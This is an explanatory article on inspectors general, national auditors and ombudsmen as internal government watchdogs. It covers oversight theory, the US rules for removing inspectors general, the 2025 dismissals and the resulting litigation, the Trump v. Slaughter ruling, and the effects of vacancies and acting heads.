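# Inspectors general, auditors and ombudsmen as internal watchdogs over government

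## What internal watchdogs are and why their position is difficult

An internal watchdog is an office that examines and reports on the conduct of the body it belongs to, or of a body that the law assigns to it. Nearly every modern state runs several. Some check whether a ministry spent its money as the legislature intended. Others investigate fraud by officials or handle complaints from people an agency has treated badly. The ministry, government or company under examination often has a say in who runs the watchdog, how much money it gets and which papers it sees.

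The basic difficulty for an internal watchdog is that it has to be close enough to officials to see their files but independent enough to report what it finds. Its staff need to know which office approves contracts, which of two spreadsheets holds the real figures and whom to ask about the discrepancy. An outsider who arrives with a list of questions will get answers to those questions and little more. But people who share a building, a budget and a boss with the officials they examine have good reasons to go easy on them.

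The US Congress faced this choice in the 1970s and tried to get the benefits of both options. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Inspectors General in the Federal Government* (2026), the Senate committee behind the Inspector General Act of 1978 saw an inherent conflict of interest wherever auditors worked under the manager whose programmes they audited. Congress kept the auditors inside the agencies but put them under a chief independent of the programme managers, and gave that chief a second line of reporting, to Congress. The committee expected some friction between these chiefs and the heads of their agencies, but judged the likely benefits much larger.

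### The three main offices

An inspector general (IG) heads an audit and investigation office inside a government agency. The US federal government has 70 IGs whose posts are established by statute. An IG may start an inquiry because a law requires it, because Congress or the president requests it, or because the IG thinks something looks wrong. The inquiry is usually an audit, an inspection or an investigation. The IG for the Department of Veterans Affairs has used all three to examine waiting times, auditing medical facilities across a whole region, inspecting a single facility, and investigating particular employees who had allegedly manipulated the figures. IGs have direct access to agency records and can issue subpoenas, take testimony under oath and hire their own staff. The agency head cannot forbid an audit, except in some cases involving national security. IGs cannot run the agency.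 They recommend changes, and managers decide whether to make them, although an investigation can lead to a prosecution or a dismissal. IGs report their results to both the agency head and Congress, which is known as dual reporting, and most of the results also reach the public.

National auditors are further removed from the agencies they examine. A supreme audit institution (SAI) is a country's national audit office, such as the Government Accountability Office (GAO) in the United States or the National Audit Office in Britain, and it works across ministries. Much of its work recurs every year, because public accounts need checking whether or not anyone suspects a problem. Auditors choose the rest themselves or take it on at the request of legislators. They examine accounts and the performance of programmes, and they too mostly make recommendations. They write mainly for the legislature.

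An ombudsman usually starts from a complaint. Someone who has lost a pension, waited two years for a permit or received a letter that makes no sense asks the ombudsman to investigate. The ombudsman reads the file, hears the agency's side and decides whether the administration behaved properly. If it did not, the ombudsman usually recommends a remedy, such as an apology, money or a fresh decision, but cannot order one. The ombudsman reports the result to the complainant and the agency, and tells the legislature about general patterns or about an agency that refuses to follow a recommendation.

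The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, classes ombudsmen and supreme audit institutions as external oversight. It wants them alongside internal controls because those controls may lack independence and objectivity. Ombudsmen and auditors are outside the ministries they examine, but they are still part of the state. Public money pays for them and politicians generally choose their leaders, so they too depend on those they oversee, though less directly than inspectors general do.

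### Principal, agent and supervisor

Economists use three roles to describe the problem. The principal wants something done, the agent does it and knows more about it than the principal, and the supervisor finds out what the agent did and tells the principal.

Suppose a minister (the principal) wants a hundred ambulances. Her procurement office (the agent) pays €60,000 each for vehicles that sell elsewhere for €50,000, and the supplier secretly gives the office a kickback. The minister sees only the invoice and the ambulances. To discover that she has overpaid by a million euros, she would have to learn the ambulance market and read the rejected bids, which she doesn't have time to do. So she employs an auditor (the supervisor), who has the time and training to do it. If the auditor reports the overpayment, the minister can punish the procurement office, and the prospect of a report may deter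 the office from overpaying at all.

The auditor is the weak point in this arrangement. A procurement office that stands to lose its share of a million euros would willingly give up part of it for a clean audit. This is collusion, in which the watchdog hides what it finds in return for some benefit from those it watches. Economists have a formal model of it. Capture can happen without a bargain. After ten years of working alongside the procurement office, the auditor may simply have come to think that ambulances cost €60,000. In both cases, though, the minister is the victim, so she has good reason to fix the arrangement. She can rotate auditors, reward them for what they find or send in a second one to check the first.

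Now suppose that the minister herself picked the supplier because her brother owns it. The arrangements that kept the auditor honest are still in place, but they now discourage honesty, because the minister who hires the auditor, sets the audit budget and receives the report also has the most to hide. She doesn't need to offer a bribe, since she can shelve the report and find a less curious auditor next year.

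The only solution is for the auditor to answer to another principal above the minister. Cameron and Gordon (2021), in *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability*, use such a chain, in which voters are the principals and elected officials are their agents. On that view, the minister is herself an agent, and the auditor should work for the people the minister answers to. In practice, this means the report must reach the legislature and the public without the minister's permission, which is the argument for dual reporting. The drawback is that principals higher up the chain know less and care less. A voter who studies ministerial accounts does all the work but shares the benefit with millions who did none, so few voters bother. Legislators have more time, but the majority may belong to the minister's own party.

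Cameron and Gordon model warnings from activists and from rival candidates. They find that a rival's warning can inform voters very well, provided voters can check it with almost no effort. If they cannot, the incumbent calls the warning fake and many people dismiss it. An auditor who can print the two price lists side by side is better placed than a rival candidate to make checking that easy. This is one reason why access to documents matters so much to these offices, and why a minister in trouble may attack the auditor's credibility before she attacks the figures.

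### Police patrols and fire alarms

*Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) named the two main ways of detecting official misconduct, and its terms are still used. In "police patrol" oversight, overseers inspect a sample of officials' work on their own initiative, hoping to catch some misconduct and deter more. In "fire alarm" oversight, they set up procedures through which citizens, firms and interest groups can complain, and then wait for complaints.

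McCubbins and Schwartz were writing about Congress, which seemed to patrol very little and had a reputation for neglecting its duty. They thought the reputation was undeserved. Relying on alarms is less work for the legislature because the people who complain do the investigating, and officials behave better when they know that somebody may complain. A legislature that waits for complaints may therefore be overseeing quite effectively.

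How useful complaints are as a warning depends on who is in a position to make them. Cameron and Gordon point to work by the economist Canice Prendergast on agencies that hand out benefits. People complain when an agency wrongly refuses them something but keep quiet when it wrongly grants them something, so officials at the top hear mostly about wrongful refusals. Other research, on judges who dissent to attract a higher court's attention, finds that someone with extreme views raises the alarm so often that superiors stop listening.

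Both problems appear in the ambulance case. A losing bidder has a motive to complain whether or not the contract was clean. The winning bidder won't complain, and the taxpayers don't know that they have each lost a few cents. If the firms take turns winning, nobody who knows about the overpayment wants to report it, and only a patrol has much chance of finding it. Patrols also miss things, because they check only a sample and officials can often guess which one. An auditor's sample will probably never include a citizen whom a local office has humiliated, so an alarm works better for her.

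Ombudsmen mostly respond to alarms, while national auditors mostly patrol, though auditors also respond when legislators pass on an allegation. Inspectors general do both. Statutes require them to carry out certain reviews every year, and they also take complaints from agency employees, whose identities they must protect. The Federalist Society's *Oversight or Abdication*, an essay from an American association of conservative and libertarian lawyers, distinguishes them from the typical whistleblower who pulls the alarm. That seems a fair description of their daily work, but an IG can also serve as an alarm for Congress. Most IGs must report a particularly serious or flagrant problem to the agency head at once. The agency head, whom the report may concern, then has seven days to send it on to Congress unaltered.

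The two methods also fail in different ways. Patrols take staff time, so a budget cut reduces them almost automatically. Alarms need less money but depend more on trust. An ombudsman's office can keep its full budget and still receive no complaints if people believe that complaining is useless or that the agency will find out who complained.

### Independence in law and in practice

An office's legal independence depends on the rules about who may dismiss its head, who sets its budget and whether it can demand documents. Roughly, an office is independent in practice if it investigates and publishes the same things it would have if nobody powerful had minded. Nobody can measure this directly, because nobody can observe what the office would have done.

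American law has no standard definition of an IG's independence, according to the Congressional Research Service. IGs derive it from separate provisions, such as appointment without regard to party, freedom to choose staff and some openness about budget requests. To explain what independence means, the Service quotes a 1989 report by GAO, the national auditor, titled *Allegations About the Independence of the Former VA Inspector General*. The report says that, to a large extent, "independence is a state of mind of the auditor". GAO added that a third party cannot easily assess how far outside influences have affected that state of mind, and that reasonable people will disagree about it.

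The remark arose from an investigation that failed to settle the question. Anonymous employees had accused an inspector general of softening, delaying or dropping audits to please the head of the agency. GAO's staff reviewed the files on nine audits and interviewed the people involved, looking for documents or for testimony that documents could support. They found no conclusive evidence that anyone had impaired his independence. In four of the nine audits, the office did long work and drafted a report but never issued it externally, and management heard the results privately. The IG said that these decisions were entirely his own. Perhaps they were, but an IG who withholds a report on its merits can leave the same files as one who withholds it after a private request, and reviewers would then find no evidence against either.

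The rules still matter. GAO claimed only that the effect of legal protections depends partly on the person who holds the post, and what that person can do also depends on the rules. A fearless auditor with no right to see the invoices cannot make an agency hand them over, and a cautious one may write a tougher report if dismissal is difficult. The rules change the consequences of pressure for both the person who applies it and the person who resists it.

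A good statute does not prove that a watchdog is good, though people are tempted to treat it as proof because it is the part outsiders can see. The number of critical reports is also an unreliable measure. If an office publishes half as many as it did five years ago, its staff may have shrunk, its head may have become timid, or the ministry may have improved.

### Where the pressure comes in

Pressure can reach a watchdog at seven points, set out here roughly in the order in which an office meets them.

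- Appointment. Whoever chooses the head of the office can choose someone who will never need pressing. The heads of the overseen bodies themselves appoint 35 of the 70 American IGs.
- Removal. This covers dismissal, transfer to another job and enforced leave. The possibility can be enough, especially for an acting head (someone who runs the office while the permanent post is vacant) who hopes to get the job. American law mostly relies on a notice requirement, under which whoever dismisses an IG must first tell Congress and give reasons.
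- Money. A government can cut the budget or release it late. Where the watchdog's funds sit inside the overseen body's own account, managers may also be able to move them elsewhere.
- Staff. A hiring freeze stops investigations without anyone having to forbid one. So does the loss of the few people who understand a technical programme. Placing loyal appointees in senior posts leaves the numbers intact and alters what the office does with them.
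- Access. Outright refusal is rare enough to make news. Delay, partial answers and claims of secrecy are easier to defend, and a complete set of documents that arrives after the decision has taken effect is of limited use.
- Publication. Someone may suppress a report, hold it past an election or black out the important paragraphs. The watchdog may also spare everyone the trouble by turning it into a private memorandum.
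- Follow-up. Because these offices mostly recommend, an overseen body can thank the watchdog warmly and do nothing. Some auditors come back to check. Canada's auditor general, as Sustainable Governance Indicators' *Is there an independent audit office?* describes, reports on the government's progress with recommendations from earlier audits.

The seven vary widely in how visible they are. A dismissal happens on a known date to a named person, and journalists know how to report it. An unfilled vacancy or a six-month wait for access to a database looks like ordinary administration, and sometimes it is. A law that makes dismissal difficult may therefore lead a determined minister to cut the watchdog's budget or restrict its access to files instead, which achieves much of the same effect and lets her deny that she intended it.

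## Appointment and removal of American inspectors general

A president can dismiss any of the 35 presidentially appointed inspectors general without proving wrongdoing. Since 1978 Congress has added little more than a duty to give reasons and a 30-day waiting period. Most of those additions followed particular dismissals. In January 2025 Donald Trump dismissed inspectors general without meeting these requirements, and a federal judge found that he had broken the law but let the dismissals stand.

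### The rules for each type of IG

The law requires IGs to be chosen for their integrity and proven ability in a field such as accounting, auditing, law or investigations. The president nominates and the Senate confirms IGs for cabinet departments, larger agencies, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and the Intelligence Community. The heads of smaller agencies and of five bodies that serve Congress, such as the Library of Congress, choose their own. Whoever appoints an IG can also remove that IG, but the Congressional Research Service lists quite different conditions for doing so.

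| IG | Who removes | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Cabinet departments and larger agencies (33 IGs) | President | Written notice to both houses of Congress 30 days ahead, with a "substantive rationale" |
| CIA and Intelligence Community (2 IGs) | President | Advance notice to the congressional intelligence committees only |
| Smaller agencies under a single head | Agency head | 30 days' notice and a substantive rationale |
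| Smaller agencies under a board or commission | The board or commission | Written agreement of two-thirds of the members, plus notice and rationale |
| Postal Service | Postal governors | Written agreement of at least seven of nine governors and three members of the Postal Regulatory Commission, and only for cause |
| Capitol Police | Capitol Police Board | Unanimous vote, plus a written explanation to Congress |
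| Four other bodies that serve Congress | Head of the body | Written explanation to Congress, with no set period of advance notice |

Only the Postal Service IG has for-cause protection, which allows dismissal only for stated reasons such as neglect or misconduct. Ten people would have to sign the charge. The Postal Service IG also serves a seven-year term, which the governors can renew. The Capitol Police IG serves five-year terms, and all other IGs serve until they leave or are removed. An incoming president therefore inherits a full set of IGs chosen by earlier presidents.

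Inspectors general who work closest to the officials who can remove them have the strongest protections. This makes some sense, because a voting rule prevents any one of those officials from dismissing an inspector general alone. A president is further from any one agency's accounts, and Gary Kepplinger, GAO's general counsel, argued that independence grows with the distance between the appointing official and the body under audit. Others respond that presidential appointment turns the post into a political reward. Distance also no longer protects independence when an audit concerns something the White House itself cares about.

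### Dismissals and the laws that followed

The 1978 Act let the president remove an IG and required him only to tell Congress why, with no deadline. On his first day in office, in January 1981, Ronald Reagan dismissed all the sitting IGs, about fifteen people. Members of both parties objected, and he rehired about a third of the IGs. The protest probably protected later IGs more than the statute did. When George H. W. Bush asked the IGs for their resignations in 1989, Congress complained and he dropped the request. For the next three decades, new presidents mostly left inherited IGs in place.

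Presidents already had to explain removals, but in 2008 Congress required them to send the explanation to both houses in writing 30 days before removing or transferring an IG, so that members could object while the IG still held the post.

Barack Obama tested the new rule within a year. In June 2009 he told Congress that he no longer had the "fullest confidence" in Gerald Walpin, the IG of the agency that runs the AmeriCorps volunteer programme. Walpin had investigated the use of AmeriCorps grants by a charity whose founder, Kevin Johnson, was an Obama supporter and by then the mayor of Sacramento. The White House immediately put Walpin on leave for the notice period. When senators complained that a loss of confidence was not a reason, a White House lawyer sent a second letter that gave several reasons, including that Walpin had seemed confused at a board meeting. Walpin sued to get his job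 back and lost.

Trump used the same formula in 2020. In April he removed Michael Atkinson, the Intelligence Community's IG, who had handled the whistleblower complaint that led to Trump's first impeachment. In May he removed Steve Linick, the State Department's IG. Linick's office was examining whether Secretary of State Mike Pompeo had staff run personal errands for him, and how the department had approved an emergency arms sale to Saudi Arabia. Pompeo said he had asked for the dismissal and denied it was retaliation. Both IGs went on leave immediately. Trump chose Stephen Akard as Linick's temporary replacement. Akard was a political appointee who kept his existing post running another office in the department.

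A law of December 2022 addressed each of these manoeuvres. A president must now give a "substantive rationale, including detailed and case-specific reasons" for removing an IG, and must tell Congress about any open or completed inquiry into that IG. The law also restricts when the president may put an IG on leave. When a presidentially appointed IG leaves, the IG's designated deputy takes over automatically. The president can choose someone else with 30 days' notice, but only someone who has recently worked in an IG's office.

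These provisions don't give anyone the power to reject a bad reason. A president could write that he wants an IG with different priorities, explain what they are, and remove the current one after the required month. The requirement for case-specific reasons does rule out dismissing many IGs at once with the same sentence. Joe Biden followed the new procedure in 2024 when he removed the IG of the Railroad Retirement Board.

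### January 2025

On the evening of 24 January 2025, the fifth day of Trump's second term, the White House personnel office dismissed more than a dozen IGs in a two-sentence email. The email cited "changing priorities", according to the entry for *Storch v. Hegseth* in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, a public database of court cases. Agency heads then cut off the IGs' access to devices, networks and buildings. Congress had received no notice. When reporters asked about the dismissals, Trump said that he did not know the IGs, that some people thought some of them were unfair or not doing their jobs, and that such removals were very standard.

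Published counts of the dismissals differ by one. *Fired watchdogs can't be reinstated despite Trump's 'obvious' law breaking, court decides*, in the trade magazine *Government Executive*, gives 17 for that day. The Congressional Research Service gives 18 for the early part of the administration. The longer period most likely explains the difference, since on 11 February Trump also dismissed Paul Martin, the IG of the US Agency for International Development, a day after Martin's office published a critical report on the freeze in foreign aid.

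Eight of the dismissed IGs sued on 12 February. They had served at the departments of Defense, Veterans Affairs, Health and Human Services, State, Agriculture, Education and Labor, and at the Small Business Administration. The case, Storch v. Hegseth, was named after Robert Storch, the Defense Department's IG, and Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of Defense. The plaintiffs argued that Trump had given Congress no notice and had given no case-specific reasons. They asked the court to declare the dismissals ineffective, order the agencies to let them work, and award back pay.

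Government lawyers answered that the limits on removal conflicted with the president's constitutional powers. They also argued, according to Law360's *STORCH et al v. HEGSETH et al*, that the Act did not require the president to wait 30 days after notifying Congress. Even on that reading he had to notify Congress, and he had not done so. The Senate Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, and 28 of his colleagues filed a brief supporting the IGs. Florida filed one supporting the government, as did Eric Soskin, whom Trump had dismissed as the Transportation Department's IG on the same night.

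### Why the judge left the dismissals in place

On 24 September 2025, eight months after the email dismissing the inspectors general, Judge Ana Reyes ruled that it was "obvious" that Trump had broken the law, but she refused to reinstate any of them.

Reyes's reasoning depended on the kind of order the IGs wanted, an injunction, which compels someone to act or to stop acting. A court grants one only if the plaintiff would otherwise suffer irreparable harm, meaning harm that money cannot make good later. Nobody disputed that the president could remove the IGs. If he had obeyed the Act, they would have worked for only another 30 days, and if she reinstated them, he could send Congress a proper letter and remove them again a month later. Bloomberg Law's *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work* (2025) quotes her as saying that their "inability to perform their duties for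 30 days is not irreparable harm". She considered the failure to notify Congress "a statutory violation, not a structural breach".

She had raised the problem in March, when she asked the IGs what harm they were suffering if they might serve only 30 days after reinstatement, and on leave. At the hearing that month, she also made clear that she did not like the idea of letting Trump break the law without consequence.

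A district judge in the same courthouse had ruled differently in the case of Rebecca Slaughter, a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. A statute protected her from dismissal without cause during her seven-year term. When Trump dismissed her without alleging any cause, the judge ordered the government to let her continue in office, though the Supreme Court later suspended that order. Slaughter had a right to keep her job for years, so losing it was serious enough to justify an injunction. A court that measures harm this way will find little in the IGs' case, because they were entitled only to about a month's delay before removal.

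A president who ignores a rule that only delays removal therefore saves a month and the trouble of writing letters, and risks little more than owing some back pay. Litigation makes matters worse, because it takes far longer than the delay it is meant to enforce. Between March and May 2025, while the judge considered the case, Trump nominated replacements for four of the eight plaintiffs.

A month's notice can still be useful when a president gives it, because an IG can finish a report and senators can demand an explanation or hold up a nominee in return. But the notice goes to Congress, so its value depends on how Congress responds. After the January dismissals, Republican senator Charles Grassley and Democratic senator Richard Durbin wrote to Trump asking for the reasons the law required, but neither house joined the lawsuit as a party.

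Reyes put off the question of back pay until the Supreme Court had decided Slaughter's case. Naham, of the legal news site Law&Crime, reported that she told both sides to inform her within 14 days of that decision whether the IGs would seek ordinary remedies such as pay. They filed a joint report on 13 July 2026, two weeks after the decision. A week later Reyes set a timetable for both sides to prepare motions for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, and scheduled a conference for late August. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse docket, last updated on 22 July, listed the case as open, with no relief for either side.

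### *Trump v. Slaughter*

On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that Congress may not protect FTC commissioners from dismissal at will. The ruling overturned *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that had upheld that protection and that Congress had relied on in creating dozens of independent agencies.

Chief Justice John Roberts's majority opinion in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) starts from the opening words of Article II of the Constitution, which place the executive power in a single president. Roberts reasoned that one person cannot carry out all the laws, so the president needs officers to help, and he can answer for how they use his power only if he can dismiss them. Roberts also drew on history, chiefly the debates of 1789, in which James Madison argued that the power to remove officials already belonged to the president. Roberts then applied the principle to the Federal Trade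 Commission, which writes binding rules, decides cases in its own hearings and sues companies in federal court. In the majority's view, each of these is an executive power, so the president must be able to remove whoever uses it.

On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court upheld for-cause protection for the governors of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that the exception rests on the Federal Reserve's "distinct historical tradition". The early national banks influenced the money supply, and presidents never fully controlled them. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, in dissent, asked why only agencies that influence monetary policy should escape the rule. IGs have no comparable predecessor from the 1790s, and the statutory office is only about fifty years old.

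### The argument over presidential removal

The case for letting presidents dismiss IGs freely is better than the events of January 2025 make it look. Many IG agents carry guns and make arrests, and an investigation can end an official's career before any court has heard the evidence. Voters cannot dismiss an IG who abuses these powers. They can vote against a president, but it is hardly fair to blame him for an official he was not allowed to remove. Madison described a chain in which the lowest officers depend on the president and the president depends on the community, and an IG whom the president cannot remove is outside that chain.

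Such an IG would not be free of politics either. Roberts argued that officials whom Congress shields from the president often end up more subservient to Congress, which writes their statutes and controls their budgets. An IG may then fear a committee chairman more than the president, and the chairman may be just as partisan.

For-cause protection can also keep a bad IG in office. An IG who takes three years over each audit and mostly audits travel claims may not be guilty of neglect or misconduct that a lawyer could prove, and without a fixed term could stay for decades. Opponents of for-cause protection have made this point to Congress since at least 2007. Presidents also have a practical need to be able to remove IGs, because an IG's warnings are of little use to a president who thinks the IG is incompetent or hostile.

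The White House made a rougher version of the accountability argument in January 2025, when it called the dismissed IGs "rogue, partisan bureaucrats". The 2022 law gave it a way to present any evidence it had for that charge against particular people. The argument also assumes that a president has formed a judgement about the person he dismisses, but Trump had said that he did not know those he dismissed.

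Supporters of the IGs can draw their reply from the majority opinion. Roberts quotes Alexander Hamilton on the two great securities that the public has when it hands over power: the restraint of public opinion and the chance to discover "with facility and clearness" the misconduct of the people it trusts. Voters can punish a president only for misconduct they know about, and IGs exist largely to uncover it. Mark Greenblatt, whom Trump dismissed as the Interior Department's IG and who did not join the lawsuit, told Government Executive that "independence is essential to effective oversight". He hoped that the ruling would lead to stronger protection.

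The notice requirement fits this answer well. It leaves the decision with the president but makes him explain it to Congress, which is supposed to hold him to account. He can still replace a poor performer by describing the poor performance in his letter, waiting 30 days and appointing somebody better. For-cause protection is harder to defend on these grounds, because it can keep a weak IG in place. The Postal Service model partly addresses this problem by attaching the protection to a fixed term, so a mediocre IG's tenure at least comes up for renewal.

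### What remains unsettled for IGs

The president could already remove the 35 presidentially appointed IGs before *Slaughter*. The decision does, however, cast doubt on whether Congress can keep the existing notice requirement or replace it with something stronger.

The majority wrote that Congress cannot modify a power that the Constitution gives to the president. A court could read that as barring the 30-day notice requirement. It could also decide that a letter and a short delay leave the power intact, unlike the Senate veto over dismissals that the Court struck down in *Myers* (1926). Reyes did not settle the question, and the motions in *Storch* may bring it back to her.

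The Supreme Court left a small opening for stronger protection. It noted that earlier decisions had distinguished the power to sue from powers "of an investigative and informative nature", which may simply help Congress to legislate. Audits fit that description fairly well, and IGs write no rules for the public and decide no cases. But they work inside executive departments, and their agents make arrests and carry out searches, which looks a good deal like law enforcement. Congress might have a better chance of securing for-cause protection for IGs if it first moved the arrests elsewhere, though this would somewhat weaken their fraud investigations.

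Agency heads appoint some IGs. Lawyers call officials who work under a department head, such as these IGs, "inferior officers", and the Court has twice allowed Congress to limit the dismissal of some of them. In *Slaughter*, the Court did not decide whether those precedents still apply, or whether a president can bypass the department head and dismiss such an officer himself. The Postal Service IG's protection against dismissal depends on the answers.

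Lower courts have begun to consider this question. In October 2026 District Judge Jesse Furman (2026) held in *Comey v. United States Department of Justice* that the dismissal of Maurene Comey, a federal prosecutor in New York, was unlawful. The attorney general appoints such prosecutors, and a civil service law allows their removal only for cause and after a hearing. The Justice Department had dismissed her by email, citing Article II. Wagner (2026), in *Judge*, quotes Furman's warning that the government's theory would "unsettle the very equilibrium of this nation's constitutional system". According to CBS News' *Trump's firings of federal officials set stage for next test*, a federal appeals court was due to take up the dismissal of two immigration judges in the autumn. Its decision will carry more weight than a ruling by one trial judge.

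IGs at agencies run by commissions may lose protection whatever the courts decide about inferior officers. Removing the IG at a five-member commission takes four votes, and the president's party usually holds only three seats, so at least one member from the other party has to agree. After *Slaughter*, the president can probably dismiss the two members from the other party. If the rule counts only sitting members, two of the remaining three could then remove the IG.

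## Budgets, staff and vacancies

A president can reduce scrutiny from an inspector general without dismissing anyone or having Congress amend the Inspector General Act. He can leave a vacant post unfilled or choose an acting inspector general, nominate someone who used to work for the agency head, and let the staff shrink.

### Empty posts

Long vacancies predate the Trump administration. GAO's *Inspectors General* (2018) found that 53 of 64 offices had lacked a permanent IG at some point in the ten fiscal years to 2016, for periods totaling two weeks to six years. The Treasury post fell vacant in 2019 and stayed vacant throughout Joe Biden's presidency.

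Published figures for the current vacancy rate differ, partly because they cover different dates and sets of posts. The main ones are in Piper's *Weakening the watchdogs*, written for the Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit that studies the federal workforce; *By leaving over 55% of presidentially appointed IG posts vacant*, by the ethics group CREW; and Pasternak's *Undoing Accountability* (2026), a report for the consumer group Public Citizen.

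| Date | Vacant | Posts counted | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2017 | 12 of 64 (19%) | All offices under the Inspector General Act | GAO |
| January 2025, when Trump took office | 32% | Senate-confirmed | Piper |
| October 2025 | More than 75% | Presidentially appointed | Pasternak |
| End of 2025 | 55% of 38 | Presidentially appointed | CREW |
| End of 2025 | 29 of 72 (40%) | All federal IGs | CREW |
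| 2026, after the fiscal 2027 budget request | More than 70% | Senate-confirmed | Piper |

Ten of the 12 vacancies in 2017 were among the 32 presidential posts, a rate of 31%. Trump inherited almost exactly the same rate in 2025, so only the later rise to three-quarters was new. The rate for all IGs is lower because agency heads fill half the posts themselves, without waiting for the Senate. Piper's last figure is hard to reconcile with CREW's, since the Senate confirmed several IGs at the end of 2025 and the rate should have been falling. Piper may have repeated an older count or used a different list of posts.

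Trump sent the Senate only nine IG nominees in 2025. Meanwhile, some offices also lost their second-in-command. The Justice Department's IG office had neither an IG nor a deputy IG, according to an organisation chart it published in June, and an assistant IG was performing the IG's duties (DOJ OIG, 2026).

### Acting heads

An office without an IG usually has an acting head, and the law limits who can serve and for how long. In 2019 the White House named the Education Department's deputy general counsel as the department's acting IG. It reversed the choice after congressional Democrats protested that he had been defending the policies he would now investigate, as Euronews (2019) reported. The 2022 law rules out such a choice by requiring that anyone the president picks have worked in an IG's office for at least 90 of the 365 days before the vacancy.

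The time limit comes from the Federal Vacancies Reform Act. It generally allows an acting head to serve for 210 days after the post falls vacant, or 300 days if the vacancy arises around a change of president, and it allows more time while a nomination is pending. The Education Department's office shows how little this can achieve. It changed heads four times in twenty months:

- In January 2025 Trump dismissed the IG, Sandra Bruce, and her deputy, René Rocque, took over.
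- In July he replaced Rocque with Heidi Semann, an investigator from the Federal Reserve's IG office.
- In December Semann ran out of time, and Mark Priebe, a senior official in the Education office, replaced her.
- In September 2026 Trump nominated Priebe for the permanent job. Priebe left the department the same day, and Rocque became acting head again.

GAO later found that the permitted period had ended on 19 November 2025, before Priebe started. Bureaucracy Times' *Six Watchdogs Get Walked Through the Senate Before the Landlord Changes* (2026) reports GAO's finding that he used the acting IG title unlawfully from December until 7 April 2026. He then led the office for about a month without the title. In May Trump nominated Semann, which made it lawful for Priebe to resume using it. GAO told the president about the violation in September, five months after it had ended.

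Leading an office without the acting title is an established way around the time limit. Glenn Fine ran the Defense Department's IG office until May 2020 as the official "performing the duties" of the inspector general, according to Federal News Network. His successor, Sean O'Donnell, did use the acting title, and GAO found that he had served unlawfully under both Trump and Biden. That ruling surprised Anne Joseph O'Connell, a law professor at Stanford, who said most commentators, including the Justice Department's lawyers, had thought that a new administration restarts the time limit.

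Critics argue that acting heads cannot plan for the long term and that some want the permanent job, which is filled by the people they investigate. The council of inspectors general, which coordinates the offices, considers acting heads weaker than permanent IGs and has pressed presidents to fill the posts. It put a running tally of vacancies online when the Export-Import Bank's post had been empty for five and a half years, according to FEDweek's *IG Vacancies Remain at Education, HHS, Treasury*.

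GAO's survey only partly supported this view. It covered nine acting IGs, 50 permanent IGs and a random sample of staff in offices that had gone more than a year without an IG. At least eight of the nine acting IGs answered "no impact" to each question about planning and carrying out work. Depending on the question, 49% to 69% of staff also saw no impact, 8% to 24% saw harm and 6% to 13% saw a benefit. However, 36% of staff and four of the acting IGs thought morale had suffered. Most permanent IGs did not consider acting IGs inherently less independent, but a similar majority thought acting IGs looked less independent, especially when they were applying for the job.

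Acting IGs are not the best judges of their own work, but their staff had less reason to flatter them, and most of the staff saw no harm either. A bigger problem is that the survey covered vacancies between 2014 and 2016, before any president had replaced one acting IG with another because his priorities had changed. Rocque's case suggests that an acting IG can stand up to a department and then be replaced, a risk the survey could not pick up. In May 2025 she wrote to House committees that the department had subjected her office to "unreasonable denials and repeated delays" while the office was reviewing staff cuts, and twelve days later Trump told Congress he was replacing her.

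Pasternak calls this retaliation. The timing fits, but Government Executive (2025) reported that Trump had given notice in April, before Rocque wrote the letter, that he would replace her with a department official. That plan was apparently not carried out. Her office may already have been asking awkward questions when he gave notice.

Trump gave Congress his reasons in the White House's *Replacement of Acting Inspector General at the Department of Education* (2025). He wrote that he must have confidence in his appointees, that Semann was the best person available, and that new leadership would better reflect "the changed priorities of my Administration". He called the notice a courtesy and denied that Congress could limit his power to remove any officer. The Supreme Court accepted this constitutional argument a year later for the Federal Trade Commission. Changed priorities are an odd reason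 to replace an auditor, because whether a department hands over its files should not depend on what the president's priorities are.

### Appointees from the administration

Filling a vacancy doesn't restore independence if the new IG comes from the agency head's own office. Pasternak cites a Government Executive count that found six of the first eight IGs appointed after January 2025 had held political or policy posts under Trump. At least three had worked for the head of the agency they now oversee. Christopher Fox, the Intelligence Community's IG, had advised Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence. John Walk, at Agriculture, and Cheryl Mason, at Veterans Affairs, had each been senior adviser to the department's secretary. The law requires presidents to choose IGs without regard to party, but it doesn't bar them from choosing people who have held political posts or worked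 for the agency's head.

The most detailed account of what followed is NOTUS's *From Watchdogs to ‘Lapdogs’*, which relies heavily on unnamed staff. Under Mason, the Veterans Affairs office stopped issuing public early warnings about urgent problems after the secretary's staff complained that the warnings were a distraction. She also cut sections about the loss of primary care doctors from a report before publication. Mason confirmed ending the warnings, which she said were burdensome and had little effect. She told staff that the cut sections were outside the report's scope. She said that she passes on the secretary's concerns but makes the final decisions herself, and that her job is "not about 'gotcha'".

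The Labor Department's new IG was Anthony D'Esposito, a former Republican congressman. Two people told NOTUS that almost immediately after arriving, he dismissed the career official who ran investigations and was leading an inquiry into the Labor Secretary's conduct. His office did not comment. He later appeared with Trump at a campaign event and told the audience to vote for every Republican they could find.

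Brian Harrison, the acting IG at Housing and Urban Development (HUD), has defended closer relations with agency heads. He told staff that Congress had meant IGs to be "the strong right arm of the secretary", and that their independence should reduce friction. An IG whom the secretary trusts may well get papers faster and see more recommendations adopted. A White House spokeswoman called Trump's nominees highly qualified and said he was restoring integrity that earlier administrations had neglected. But the Senate committee behind the 1978 Act expected friction and thought it worth having. An IG who clears the timing of reports with the secretary has given up much of what the Act was for.

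A president or agency head can also place a political appointee in an IG's office without making them its head. CREW says Gabbard put an adviser who reported to her in the Intelligence Community IG's office. Jared Huffman, a Democratic congressman, said in August 2026 that the administration had placed Dennis Kirk in the Interior Department IG's office before formally nominating him to run it. Kirk co-wrote the chapter on managing the bureaucracy in Project 2025, a conservative plan for a second Trump term. The office would not tell Bureaucracy Times who had authorised the placement or whether any safeguards applied. An appointee in that position might learn which investigations are under way. Three months in an IG's office could also help an appointee qualify as acting head elsewhere if another post later fell vacant.

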